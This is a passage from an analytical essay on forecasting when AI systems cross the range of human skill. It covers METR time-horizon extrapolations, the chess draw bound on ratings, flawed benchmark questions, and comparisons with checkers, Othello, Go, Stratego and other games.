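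Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, the skill of the basic language model and the skill added by training it to reason step by step. Each ability follows its own S-curve. They show mathematically that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until its last component levels off. In this model, exponential growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. They estimate the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for the basic models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, and the model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then the best systems had passed the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable, so the data needed to decide between the two forecasts were missing.

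They present the model as a plausible alternative and say continued exponential growth is plausible too. A version for the ICML conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated aim is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time, including an S-curve. All four fitted METR's recent data about equally well. Their forecasts were very different:

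| Shape | Half of one-month tasks solved | Half of 125-year tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential horizon growth | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) growth | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour exponential or slightly faster growth. Adding the earlier systems barely changed how well the curves fit relative to one another. To choose among them, a forecaster therefore needs information from outside the series, such as how much more the training methods can improve performance.

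A bend in the curve could come from the tasks rather than from a change in how fast ability is growing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI systems and compared this with the time it took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A system could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest gain in ability, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took a much larger gain. Nobody knows whether difficulty would keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If those tasks were unusually hard for their length, the horizon would level off while ability kept growing at the old rate.

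### The draw bound in chess

Chess offers a better way to estimate a ceiling, because the rules contain information that a curve of past ratings doesn't. Regan gives an argument based on draws. Suppose that an engine with rating R can draw at least a share d of its games against any opponent, however strong. Even if it loses all the others, it scores d/2 points per game and the opponent scores 1 − d/2. The ratio of their scores is

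(1 − d/2) / (d/2) = 2/d − 1

Under the Elo formula every factor of ten in this ratio corresponds to 400 points. By playing this engine, then, nobody can earn a rating above

R + 400 × log10(2/d − 1)

With d = 0.1, for example, the opponent takes at most 95 per cent of the points. The ratio is 19, its logarithm is 1.279, and the lead is about 512 points. The last column applies the bound to Stockfish's 3792 on the CCRL blitz list:

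| Share of games the engine can always draw | Highest possible ratio of scores | Highest possible lead | Ceiling if R = 3792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 to 1 | 512 | 4304 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 191 | 3983 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 to 1 | 35 | 3827 |

The bound is finite for any d above zero, but it goes to infinity as d approaches zero. It was of no use in 1989, because nobody had reason to think that Deep Thought could draw a fixed share of games against a perfect opponent. The bound becomes informative only once programs are strong enough to draw against any opponent.

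The argument makes several assumptions:

- *The draws must hold against every opponent, including one that has studied the engine.* An engine that always played the same moves would fail this condition, because an opponent who had found one win could repeat it. Regan suggests that the engine may need to choose at random among slightly inferior moves.
- *A perfect opponent must be unable to force a win.* Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, but no one has proved it. If one colour had a forced win, an opponent who knew it would win every game with that colour.
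- *The Elo formula must hold for large differences between engines.* A player who takes 95 per cent of the points from one engine may do better or worse against others than the formula predicts.

The value of d is also hard to measure. Testers can count how often Stockfish draws against existing engines, but d is the share of games it would draw against the best possible opponent, which is probably lower. Using the observed share in the formula therefore tends to underestimate the ceiling.

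The same formula provides a rough check on whether engine ratings make sense on the human scale. Carlsen's record rating is 910 points below 3792, and the bound allows a lead that large only if d is at most about 0.01. So if Carlsen at his best could draw more than one game in a hundred against Stockfish, however Stockfish played, then 3792 is too high as a rating on the human scale.

### Compressed ratings and perfect play

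Draws also make it harder to see how far apart the best engines are. If two engines draw 90 per cent of their games and the stronger one wins all the rest, it scores 55 per cent, a rating lead of only 35 points. If they draw 98 per cent and it wins the rest, its lead is 7 points. An engine could therefore improve a great deal and gain very little on a rating list where most of its opponents can hold a draw.

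The rating formula can shrink the differences further. Larry Kaufman, who had worked on the engine Rybka 3, explained how in a forum thread started by Schröder (2021), *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*. CCRL calculates its ratings with BayesElo, while the testing group CEGT uses Ordo, which applies the normal Elo formula. BayesElo counts a draw as a win plus a loss, whereas the normal formula counts it as half of each, so a draw pulls two ratings closer together under BayesElo. Kaufman thought this had shrunk the differences by about 10 per cent a few years earlier. By 2021 the top engines drew so often that he suspected up to half of the gain from a new version was missing from BayesElo ratings.

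Kaufman also reported a distortion in the other direction. He tested engines rated from about 2000 up to the strongest of the day against Lc0, which chooses its moves with a neural network, and the rating differences between them shrank to about two thirds of those on the usual lists. Stockfish's rating of 3792 is 1,792 points above 2000. Scaling that gap by the same factor would leave about 1,195 points and give Stockfish a rating near 3200. Kaufman concluded that the progress was real but overstated.

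These effects make it hard to interpret ratings that level off. Frequent draws could have caused the slowdown on the Swedish list after 2020 even if the engines were still improving.

Published estimates of the rating for perfect play are informal. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, predicts that no player or program will ever exceed about 4000. Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, reasons that chess is a draw and that an engine of that strength could steer any game into one. He developed the article partly as a conversation with ChatGPT and gives no calculation for the number. One of his readers reports extrapolating the share of draws in engine games around 2010, as thinking times and ratings increased. The result was about 3800, but the reader now considers 3700 more accurate.

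Stockfish 18's rating with shuffled starting positions is already above 4000, at 4093, most likely because lopsided positions produce fewer draws, which lets ratings spread further apart. This doesn't refute Friedel, who was writing about ordinary chess, but a figure like 4000 means little unless the rating list is named. The reader's estimate of 3700 is below today's 3792 on the blitz list. The estimate may have been too low, or the two scales may differ by a hundred points.

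A perfect player may not have the highest possible rating. An engine that could only identify which moves keep a draw might draw against a weak opponent, while a slightly imperfect engine that set traps would win. The trap-setting engine could therefore earn the higher rating in a pool with many weak players.

This uncertainty doesn't matter much for the original forecasting problem, because every estimate above exceeds the best human rating by at least 800 points. A forecaster in 1989 only needed to know that the ceiling was several hundred points above Kasparov's rating, and Hsu's team was already planning for a machine 500 points stronger than him.

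### Flawed questions

A test score can't exceed 100 per cent, but the real maximum is lower if some questions have wrong answers in the key or can't be solved as written. A forecaster may therefore still have to estimate the ceiling, which is the hardest part of the problem. Given a ceiling, the forecaster can avoid impossible predictions by extrapolating the odds, score / (ceiling − score), instead of the score. The same transformation turns an expected score into an Elo difference.

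Suppose that 15 per cent of the questions are unusable in this way, so that a perfect solver would score 85. A program now scores 50 and the best human scores 80. With an assumed ceiling of 100, the odds have to rise from 50/50 = 1 to 80/20 = 4, which takes two doublings. With the true ceiling of 85, they have to rise from 50/35 = 1.43 to 80/5 = 16, which takes about three and a half doublings. If the odds grow at the same rate in both cases, a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 will predict that the program will match the best human in little more than half the time it will actually take. The program could never reach a target of 90, because that is above the true ceiling.

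FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent on the old version. Some of the errors may have been harmless, so the real maximum was between 58 and 100 per cent, and nobody could have worked it out from the scores alone.

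The corrected set has 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set that month, about 42 problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strongest systems. A better system could now gain one problem at most, and two systems as far apart in ability as Deep Thought and Stockfish could get the same score.

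Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, find that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They also point to contamination, in which test questions appear in a system's training data. This raises scores without a matching rise in ability, so a system can reach the top of a test before its ability warrants it.

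### When the tasks run out

METR's time horizon has no maximum mark, but measuring it still requires tasks that the best systems usually fail. The horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of success rate falls to 50 per cent. If a system solves most of even the longest tasks, that length is beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

METR reported that it tried to stay ahead of this in January 2026 by enlarging its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. No task was longer than 30 hours. A few months later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because there weren't enough hard tasks to limit its upper end. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements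 above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve and on human task times that are often guesses, and both weaknesses get worse near the top. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent systems by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate of the human time for 29 per cent of the tasks, because it had no usable human attempts. The problem is greatest for long tasks. In a reply to the trajectory reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

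In chess, the test gets harder as programs improve because each new engine becomes an opponent for the next. Draws eventually weakened this effect, but only once engines were far stronger than the best humans. A set of tasks gets harder only when someone writes harder ones, and each human attempt at a 40-hour task takes an expert a working week.

METR released longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, along with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when AI systems had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A system can therefore be near the top of a set of automatically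 scored tasks but far from the best humans at work that needs judgement.

Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. He reports that the length of real research tasks that systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Real work differs from METR's tasks in many ways, so this doesn't settle whether the trend in METR's chart will slow. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the question is about METR's tasks or real work before estimating a ceiling for either.

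### Checks for a nearby ceiling

A forecaster can test for a nearby ceiling before trusting an extrapolation. Several of these checks follow remedies that Sandberg and colleagues suggest:

1. *Look for the limit outside the data.* Use the rules of the game, the maximum mark or the longest task in the set. A ceiling from one of these sources is worth more than one from a fitted curve.
2. *Audit the questions that every strong program gets wrong.* Ask independent experts to solve them without seeing the key. If the experts agree with one another and disagree with the key, lower the ceiling accordingly.
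3. *Count the items between the human top and the ceiling.* On a 43-question test each question is worth 2.3 percentage points. If the best human is two questions short of full marks, a single bad question can change the crossing date by years.
4. *Count the tasks that the best program usually fails.* When only a handful remain, its score says little about how good it is, and the next program's score will say less.
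5. *Refit the curve to older data.* Pretend that the series ended one year ago, then two years ago, and compare the estimated ceilings. If the estimate has risen with each new year of data, treat the latest one as a lower bound.
6. *Forecast under several fixed ceilings.* Calculate the crossing date for a ceiling just above the human top, for one at twice that distance, and for no ceiling at all. If the dates are close together, the ceiling can be ignored. If they are far apart, report all of them.
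7. *In a game, give the best program more thinking time.* If extra time brings more draws and hardly any wins against its normal version, the scale is running out for that program. Stockfish 8's small gains at high speeds were a sign of this.
8. *Change the opponents and the rating formula.* A slowdown that disappears when the testers switch from BayesElo to Ordo, or bring in an engine of a different design, came from the measurement.

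## Comparing chess with other games

A method that fits the record of chess could still fail elsewhere. Other games give the forecaster a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to make a starting estimate for a new one. The table lists nine such games, with chess for comparison. For each, it gives the years from the first notable program to the event that best marks a program reaching the top of the human skill scale.

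| Game | First program of note | Crossing event | Date | Years taken | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Strachey's program, 1951 | Tinsley resigns a title match to Chinook | 1994 | 43 | Poor for the date, good for later years |
| Othello | Iago, about 1982 | Logistello beats Murakami 6–0 | 1997 | 15 | Good for superiority, poor for when it began |
| Backgammon | BKG 9.8, 1979 | TD-Gammon narrowly loses a 100-game match | 1998 | 19 | Fair; suggests rough equality |
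| Scrabble | Shapiro and Smith's program, 1977 | Maven beats Logan 9–5 | 1998 | 21 | Few games, but a good analysis of errors |
| Chess | Bernstein's program, 1957 | Rybka's rating passes Kasparov's record | 2006 | 49 | Fair; uncertain link between rating pools |
| Go | Zobrist's program, 1968 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | 2017 | 49 | Good |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Unclear | Ponanza beats the reigning Meijin, Amahiko Sato | 2017 at the latest | Unknown | Poor for the date; few games |
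| Poker (two-player, no-limit) | Orac, 1984 | Libratus beats four leading players | 2017 | 33 | Good for this form of poker |
| StarCraft and StarCraft II | Built-in opponent, 1998 | AlphaStar reaches high professional level | 2018 | 20 | Disputed |
| Stratego | DeepNash, 2022 | Ataraxos beats Niemeijer 15–1 with 4 draws | 2025 | 3 | Good, but mainly one opponent |

The nine known durations range from 3 to 49 years, with a median of 21. They don't all start from the same skill level. The chess figure starts with a program at beginner level, while the Stratego figure starts with one that already played like an expert. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that set out to measure such durations, changed its aim partly because developers had tested some programs only against experts, so there was no date for when those programs reached lower levels.

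### Checkers

Christopher Strachey's checkers program first ran in London in July 1951, and Arthur Samuel showed his own on television in 1956. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's research newsletter called a former Connecticut champion. Nealey first won that title four years later, according to a history quoted in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Many people still concluded from this one game that computers had mastered checkers. In the late 1970s a team at Duke University thought its program might be among the ten best players in the world, but the world champion, Marion Tinsley, dismissed the idea.

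Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. A year later it had qualified to play for the world championship, but the checkers federations refused to sanction the match, so the organisers created a separate man–machine title. Tinsley won the first match for that title in 1992, with four wins to Chinook's two over 40 games. If the other 34 games were draws, he scored 21 points out of 40, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points.

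The rematch in 1994 began with six draws. Tinsley then resigned the match and the title, citing his health, and the title passed to Chinook without a decisive test. He learned the following week that he had cancer, and he died eight months later. In the 1992 match, 85 per cent of the games were drawn. At that rate, six games in a row would all be drawn about 38 per cent of the time, so the draws were not new evidence about who was stronger. AI Impacts uses 1994 as the crossing date but says only that Chinook was close to the best player's level.

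Tinsley was also far better than any other human, so the human top fell when he died. Chinook lost no games after 1994, and when its makers retired it from human competition in 1997, it was rated 200 points above the best remaining player. Some of that lead came from Chinook's improvement and some from Tinsley's absence. The crossing-date formula assumes that the human top rises slowly and steadily, an assumption that can be badly wrong in a game with one dominant player.

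In 2007 Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers, meaning that they found a way for either side to force a draw from the starting position. A program that can always draw has d = 1 in the draw bound, so nobody can earn a higher rating than the program by playing it, and its rating is the ceiling. That ceiling had probably been close to the top human level. If the Chinook of 1992 could have drawn 85 per cent of its games against any opponent, no player could have been more than about 53 points above it. In chess, by contrast, engines have kept improving for two decades after passing the best humans.

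### Othello

Othello players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. Paul Rosenbloom's program Iago dominated other programs in the early 1980s but lost both of its games against world-class humans. The claim that it was of world-championship strength rested on its ability to predict 59 per cent of the moves that experts played. By the end of the decade, Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan's program Bill beat Iago in every test game. Bill also won a single game against the highest-rated American player, and its developers suggested that it might be the best Othello player in the world.

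Michael Buro's Othello program, Logistello, played in 25 computer tournaments in the 1990s and won 18 of them. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of a match, by a total of 264 discs to 120. A program only as strong as Murakami would win all six games just 1.6 per cent of the time. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the program was better than the champion than Deep Blue's one-point win in chess the same year.

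The match doesn't show when programs first overtook humans. Specialists suspected by the mid-1990s that this had already happened, but nobody had arranged a proper contest. Before the match, Buro tested Bill, one of the earlier programs, on a 1997 computer. Searching eight or nine plies, it was only about as good as Logistello searching three, a level that Buro called mediocre for a human. He thought that human players might have improved a great deal since the 1980s, or that the earlier claims of program superiority might have rested on unreliable methods. A forecaster would have dated the overtaking to around 1989 by trusting those claims, or to 1997 by waiting for a match, and the true date was probably in between.

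### Backgammon and Scrabble

Luck with the dice makes a short backgammon match even less informative than a short chess match. In 1979 BKG 9.8, a program by Hans Berliner, who later built Hitech, beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Berliner then analysed the games and found that the program missed the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, while Villa made the right play almost every time. The program was therefore the weaker player, and it owed this first win over a champion to better dice.

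Gerry Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which learned from about 1.5 million games against itself, was much stronger. In 1998 it played 100 games against the world champion, Malcolm Davis, and lost by eight points. A forecast of when a program would first win a match against a champion would have resolved 19 years before programs were level with the best players.

Maven, Brian Sheppard's Scrabble program, lost a two-game match in 1997 against Adam Logan, one of North America's best players. In 1998 it beat a team of the world champion and the runner-up 6–3, and beat Logan 9–5. Maven won 15 of these 25 games, and a player equal to its opponents would do at least that well 21 per cent of the time. An analysis of the moves in the second Logan match is more convincing evidence that Maven was stronger. Maven lost an average of nine points a game through mistakes, while Logan lost 40. As in chess, the individual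 moves hold more information than the results, and in Scrabble the analyst can measure errors directly in points.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. After one move by each side, about 130,000 positions are possible, compared with 400 in chess. Programs could not search every line, and programmers had trouble writing an evaluation function. One programmer counted more than 50 components that a strong program needed, and the weakest component limited the program's overall strength.

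These difficulties led to very long forecasts. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Thompson and colleagues cite this as a forecast that turned out wrong. In 2001 specialists in computer games were only a little more optimistic, expecting that a program of world-championship strength would need many decades of research. Even after AlphaGo's first win over a professional in 2015, Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of all time, said he could beat it.

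The early record of Go programs offered little to extrapolate from. The data for this period are partly informed guesses, because programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). These data suggest that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. Progress sped up in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many continuations and counting how often they lead to a win. By 2011 the program Zen had reached 5 dan on the amateur scale, better than the vast majority of hobbyists.

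Thompson and colleagues find that Go programs, including AlphaGo, gained an average of 84 Elo points a year over the whole period from the 1970s, more than twice the 37.6 they found for chess. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 points in Go (standard error 24), nearly the same as the 242 in chess. Go programs improved faster mostly because their computing power grew faster. It doubled about once a year after 1990, which corresponds to 74 points a year at 246 points per tenfold increase. Chess programs' computing power grew 38 per cent a year, which corresponds to 34 points a year.

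As in chess, the 246 points combine the effects of faster machines and better software. Computing power accounts for only 49 per cent of the variance in Go ratings, compared with 88 per cent in chess, and the typical program was almost 400 points from the fitted line. That distance corresponds to a 40-fold difference in computing power, or nearly five years of average progress, so a forecaster who had known the line exactly would still have been unsure of the date by several years.

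### The matches from 2015 to 2017

AlphaGo, developed by the London company DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. The first version began by learning from the moves of expert humans. It played three important matches:

- In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before.
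- In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1.
- In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in a three-game match.

A program only as strong as Lee would score 4–1 or better against him in about 19 per cent of five-game matches, so Grace uses later evidence to date the crossing. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had won 89 of 100 games against the version that played Ke Jie. If the older version could win more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the new one should win more than half of its games against him.

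This step relies on games between related programs, which exaggerate differences in strength. A score of 89 per cent corresponds to a lead of 363 points, or 218 points after the 40 per cent discount from the Stockfish comparison. With the smaller lead, the older version would need to win at least 22 per cent of its games against Ke. A program with a 22 per cent chance of winning each game would win a three-game match only about one time in eight, so 2017 still looks like the latest plausible date.

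The size of the lead that programs then gained is much less certain. Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5135 and the human champion Shin Jinseo a rating of 3800. As with today's chess engines, the 1335-point gap can't be taken literally, because the program's rating comes from self-play and the human's from games against other humans.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage questioned whether the jump was as surprising as it looked. He granted that the win may have come a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance. But that trend came from small teams with modest hardware, and a forecaster should have expected more from a large, well-funded project. He argued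 that one would have to adjust the trend for effort, data and hardware before asking whether AlphaGo had departed from it, and that almost nobody modelled trends this way.

DeepMind's tests support the point about hardware. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reproduces a graph by Brundage of AlphaGo's rating on larger and larger machines. Exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in Elo, or slightly less. The history of computer Go also supports this point. Tournaments in the 1990s required every program to run on an ordinary single-processor machine and finish its moves within 30 minutes. These rules made competitions fair and cheap, but the results didn't show how well a program could play with a thousand processors.

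Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion in a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though nearly all its technology already existed. In his view, its technical precursors would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. If he is right, smooth progress in the inputs to a field doesn't guarantee smooth progress in results.

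The size of AlphaGo's jump depends partly on which earlier programs one compares it with. Accounts that go straight from weak programs to a champion leave out the years from 2011 to 2015, when the best programs were about as good as strong amateurs. The same wiki page also raises the question of whether DeepMind's internal versions jumped or improved step by step. If they improved step by step, the public would have seen a jump only because the company announced few results.

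A rough calculation puts a team with a hundred times its rivals' computing power 492 points ahead, at 246 points per tenfold increase. That is about six years of average progress, and it is an upper estimate because the 246 includes software gains. Extra computing power could therefore explain a lead of a few years without any new idea. Such a lead is also only slightly larger than the usual scatter around the line, and the ratings of Go programs are too imprecise to show whether any of AlphaGo's lead remains after adjusting for computing power.

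Brundage and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right, because a jump caused by a sudden increase in spending is still a jump. A forecaster who extrapolated Go ratings against time would have predicted too late a date. Extrapolating against computing power could have worked better, but only if the forecaster also anticipated that a large company would enter the field. In chess, Hsu's team gave forecasters this kind of information by publishing its plan seven years before the match.

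Even with the right figure for computing power, a 1997 forecast for Go would have spanned a wide range of dates. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, which is almost 13 doublings. Starting from 1997, those doublings would take until 2010 if computers doubled in speed every year, until 2016 if they doubled every 18 months, and until 2023 if they doubled every two years. The middle date is correct, but in 1997 nobody knew how much computing power Go would require.

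### Hidden information

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the type of an enemy piece only when it fights. A good player has to bluff, so the best move depends on what the opponent believes and on what the player would have done with different pieces in the same positions. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the methods that worked in poker did not transfer to Stratego because they need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

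DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it learned to choose moves directly from self-play. DeepNash reached the all-time top three on the online platform Gravon, and Google DeepMind (2022) announced that Stratego "has now been mastered". That announcement was too early, as Sokota and his co-authors judge that humans were still better.

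The Stratego program Ataraxos uses a network trained to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, it draws likely arrangements from this network, plays out the candidate moves under each one and adjusts its choice. In July 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in Stratego's history, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 85 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points.

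The conditions were also unusually favourable to the human. Sokota and colleagues spread the 20 games over three weeks, told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him and paid him extra for each win or draw. Between games he could look for the program's weaknesses, and he had more time and more games to find them than Kasparov had against the rebuilt Deep Blue. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Twenty games against one top player would not satisfy the resolution rule proposed for chess, but the match meets the rule's conditions on rest and preparation better than Deep Blue's did.

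Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at current prices. A better method had cut the cost several hundredfold in three years. Someone forecasting from computing power alone would have wrongly expected the stronger program to use more of it.

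The evidence is weaker for StarCraft, a real-time strategy game in which players command armies and see only part of the map. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) starts with the 1998 game's built-in computer opponent, which had information that human players lack, and ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the sequel. Korzekwa (2020) lists AlphaStar's level as superhuman, while the summary of the same study gives it as "high professional". Programs can also issue commands very quickly, so they may win partly through speed rather than better decisions.

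### How long the human range takes

Some people expect machines to cross the human range quickly in any field. They argue that the difference between a beginner and a champion is small compared with the full range of possible ability, so a program that has reached the beginner's level should soon pass the champion. AI Impacts has measured this time in several fields:

| Field | Start and end of the range | Time taken |
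|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman, 1957–2006 | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Beginner to superhuman, about 1956–1994 | About 38 years, and at least 33 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman, before 1987–2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional, 1998–2018 | About 21 years |
| Classifying images from ImageNet, a large photo collection | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

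In all four games, programs took decades to cross the range of human skill, which is strong evidence against a general rule that it takes a year or two. The choice of starting point did not inflate the chess figure. AI Impacts found a graph showing a machine above 1000 as early as 1950 but used 1957 instead, partly to avoid making the human range look too wide.

The end points are more debatable. Ending the chess range with Deep Blue's match instead of Rybka's rating shortens it from 49 years to 40. The starting point for checkers is about as debatable, because AI Impacts infers beginner level partly from a story that Samuel's demonstration raised IBM's share price by fifteen points. These choices can change a figure by a decade, but not by a factor of ten.

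A better argument for expecting faster crossings is that the time depends on which part of the range one measures, and the top part can go quickly. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player 19 months after its first win over a professional. In chess, Deep Blue's match win came more than eight years after Deep Thought's first tournament win over a grandmaster, and reliable superiority came about 17 years after Deep Thought's win. Someone who starts counting when programs first beat professionals should therefore expect a shorter wait than the figures in the table, although the wait differed widely between these two games.

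A single training run can also cross the whole range in hours or days. According to Smithsonian Magazine, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to become the world's best chess player in four hours and mastered shogi in two. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game with hidden information that was trained in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. But these times exclude the search for a method that worked, and the decades in the table went mostly to that search and to waiting for faster computers. A forecaster can therefore use the training time only when a suitable method already exists.

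The calendar time also depends on how fast people add computing power. Thompson and his co-authors found that the computing power used for chess grew by 38 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about seven million over 49 years. If crossing the range of human skill always needed the same increase, it would take 23 years with computing power doubling every year and less than seven with a tenfold increase every year. These estimates assume that software research keeps pace, and the factor of seven million comes from one game. Still, they are a good reason not to apply the old durations unchanged to a field where spending is growing much faster.

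### Using other games to adjust a forecast

Four features of a game help explain the differences in the table. Each can change a forecast, but no one has enough cases to say by exactly how many years.

Forecasters should predict earlier dates for games that suit computer search. In Othello, a single move can flip many discs, which makes it hard for humans to look ahead, and programs play the last phase perfectly. Chess gives programs a similar but smaller advantage. Whether a program can evaluate positions quickly and reliably is a better guide than the number of legal moves alone. Scrabble has about 700 legal moves on average, compared with about 40 in chess, but Maven played extremely well because it knew the whole dictionary and could quickly narrow the list to a few dozen candidates.

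Hidden information used to justify forecasting a later date, especially when a game had a lot of it. This argument has weakened since 2025. Sokota and colleagues used the same approach to beat three of the top four players of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego, and to set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi. They limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. A forecaster should now allow less extra time for hidden information in a two-player board game than in a negotiation between people.

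The amount of research effort can bring the date forward or push it back. Decades may pass before anyone makes a serious attempt at a neglected game, so slow progress partly reflects a lack of interest. When a company like IBM or DeepMind starts a project, the forecaster should immediately raise the expected rate of improvement, because the old ratings don't reflect the new team's work. A large budget isn't enough to guarantee reaching the top, as DeepNash shows.

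A change of method is harder to foresee. Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks transformed Go after decades of slow progress, and extrapolating the ratings of the 1990s would not have predicted either. The possibility of such a change is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates more than to move its centre. Once a method has worked in one game, though, the forecasts for similar games should immediately move to earlier dates. In 2001 specialists thought that a world-championship shogi program was still a few decades away, but it took 16 years at most. In spring 2017 the program Ponanza used the same kind of search that had worked in chess to beat Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the game's highest.

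Go also provides a test of the table using only what was known in 1998. By then people had been writing Go programs for 30 years, so games with shorter crossings, such as Othello, were no longer useful models. That left checkers, which took 43 years, and chess, which took 40, counting to the Deep Blue match. Adding these to 1968 gives 2011 and 2008, six and nine years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Both forecasts were much closer than Hut's hundred years, an informed guess about how hard the game was, which pointed to 2097. They were still too early, as one would expect, since in 1998 no completed crossing could be longer than the short history of computing.

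The sample is still very small. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only chess, Go, checkers, StarCraft and one medical task, the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. If the nine known durations in the first table and the next one were random draws from the same population, the next would have a one-in-five chance of falling outside the range of the first nine, 3 to 49 years. The cases also aren't independent, and may amount to only three or four separate pieces of evidence. Four of the ten crossing dates fall between 1994 and 1998, and another four in 2017 or 2018, because programs for different games used the same methods and generations of hardware.

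The table also leaves out games in which programs have not yet reached the top of the human scale, which makes the typical duration look too short. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) names two such games, Diplomacy and bridge. In Diplomacy, a negotiation game, Meta's program Cicero ranked among the top 10 per cent of players in an online league. In bridge, a program beat world champions in 2022, but only in a version without bidding, the phase in which partners exchange information about their cards. Programmers began working on bridge in the early 1960s, so bridge has already taken longer than any game in the table.

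## Weighing expert predictions

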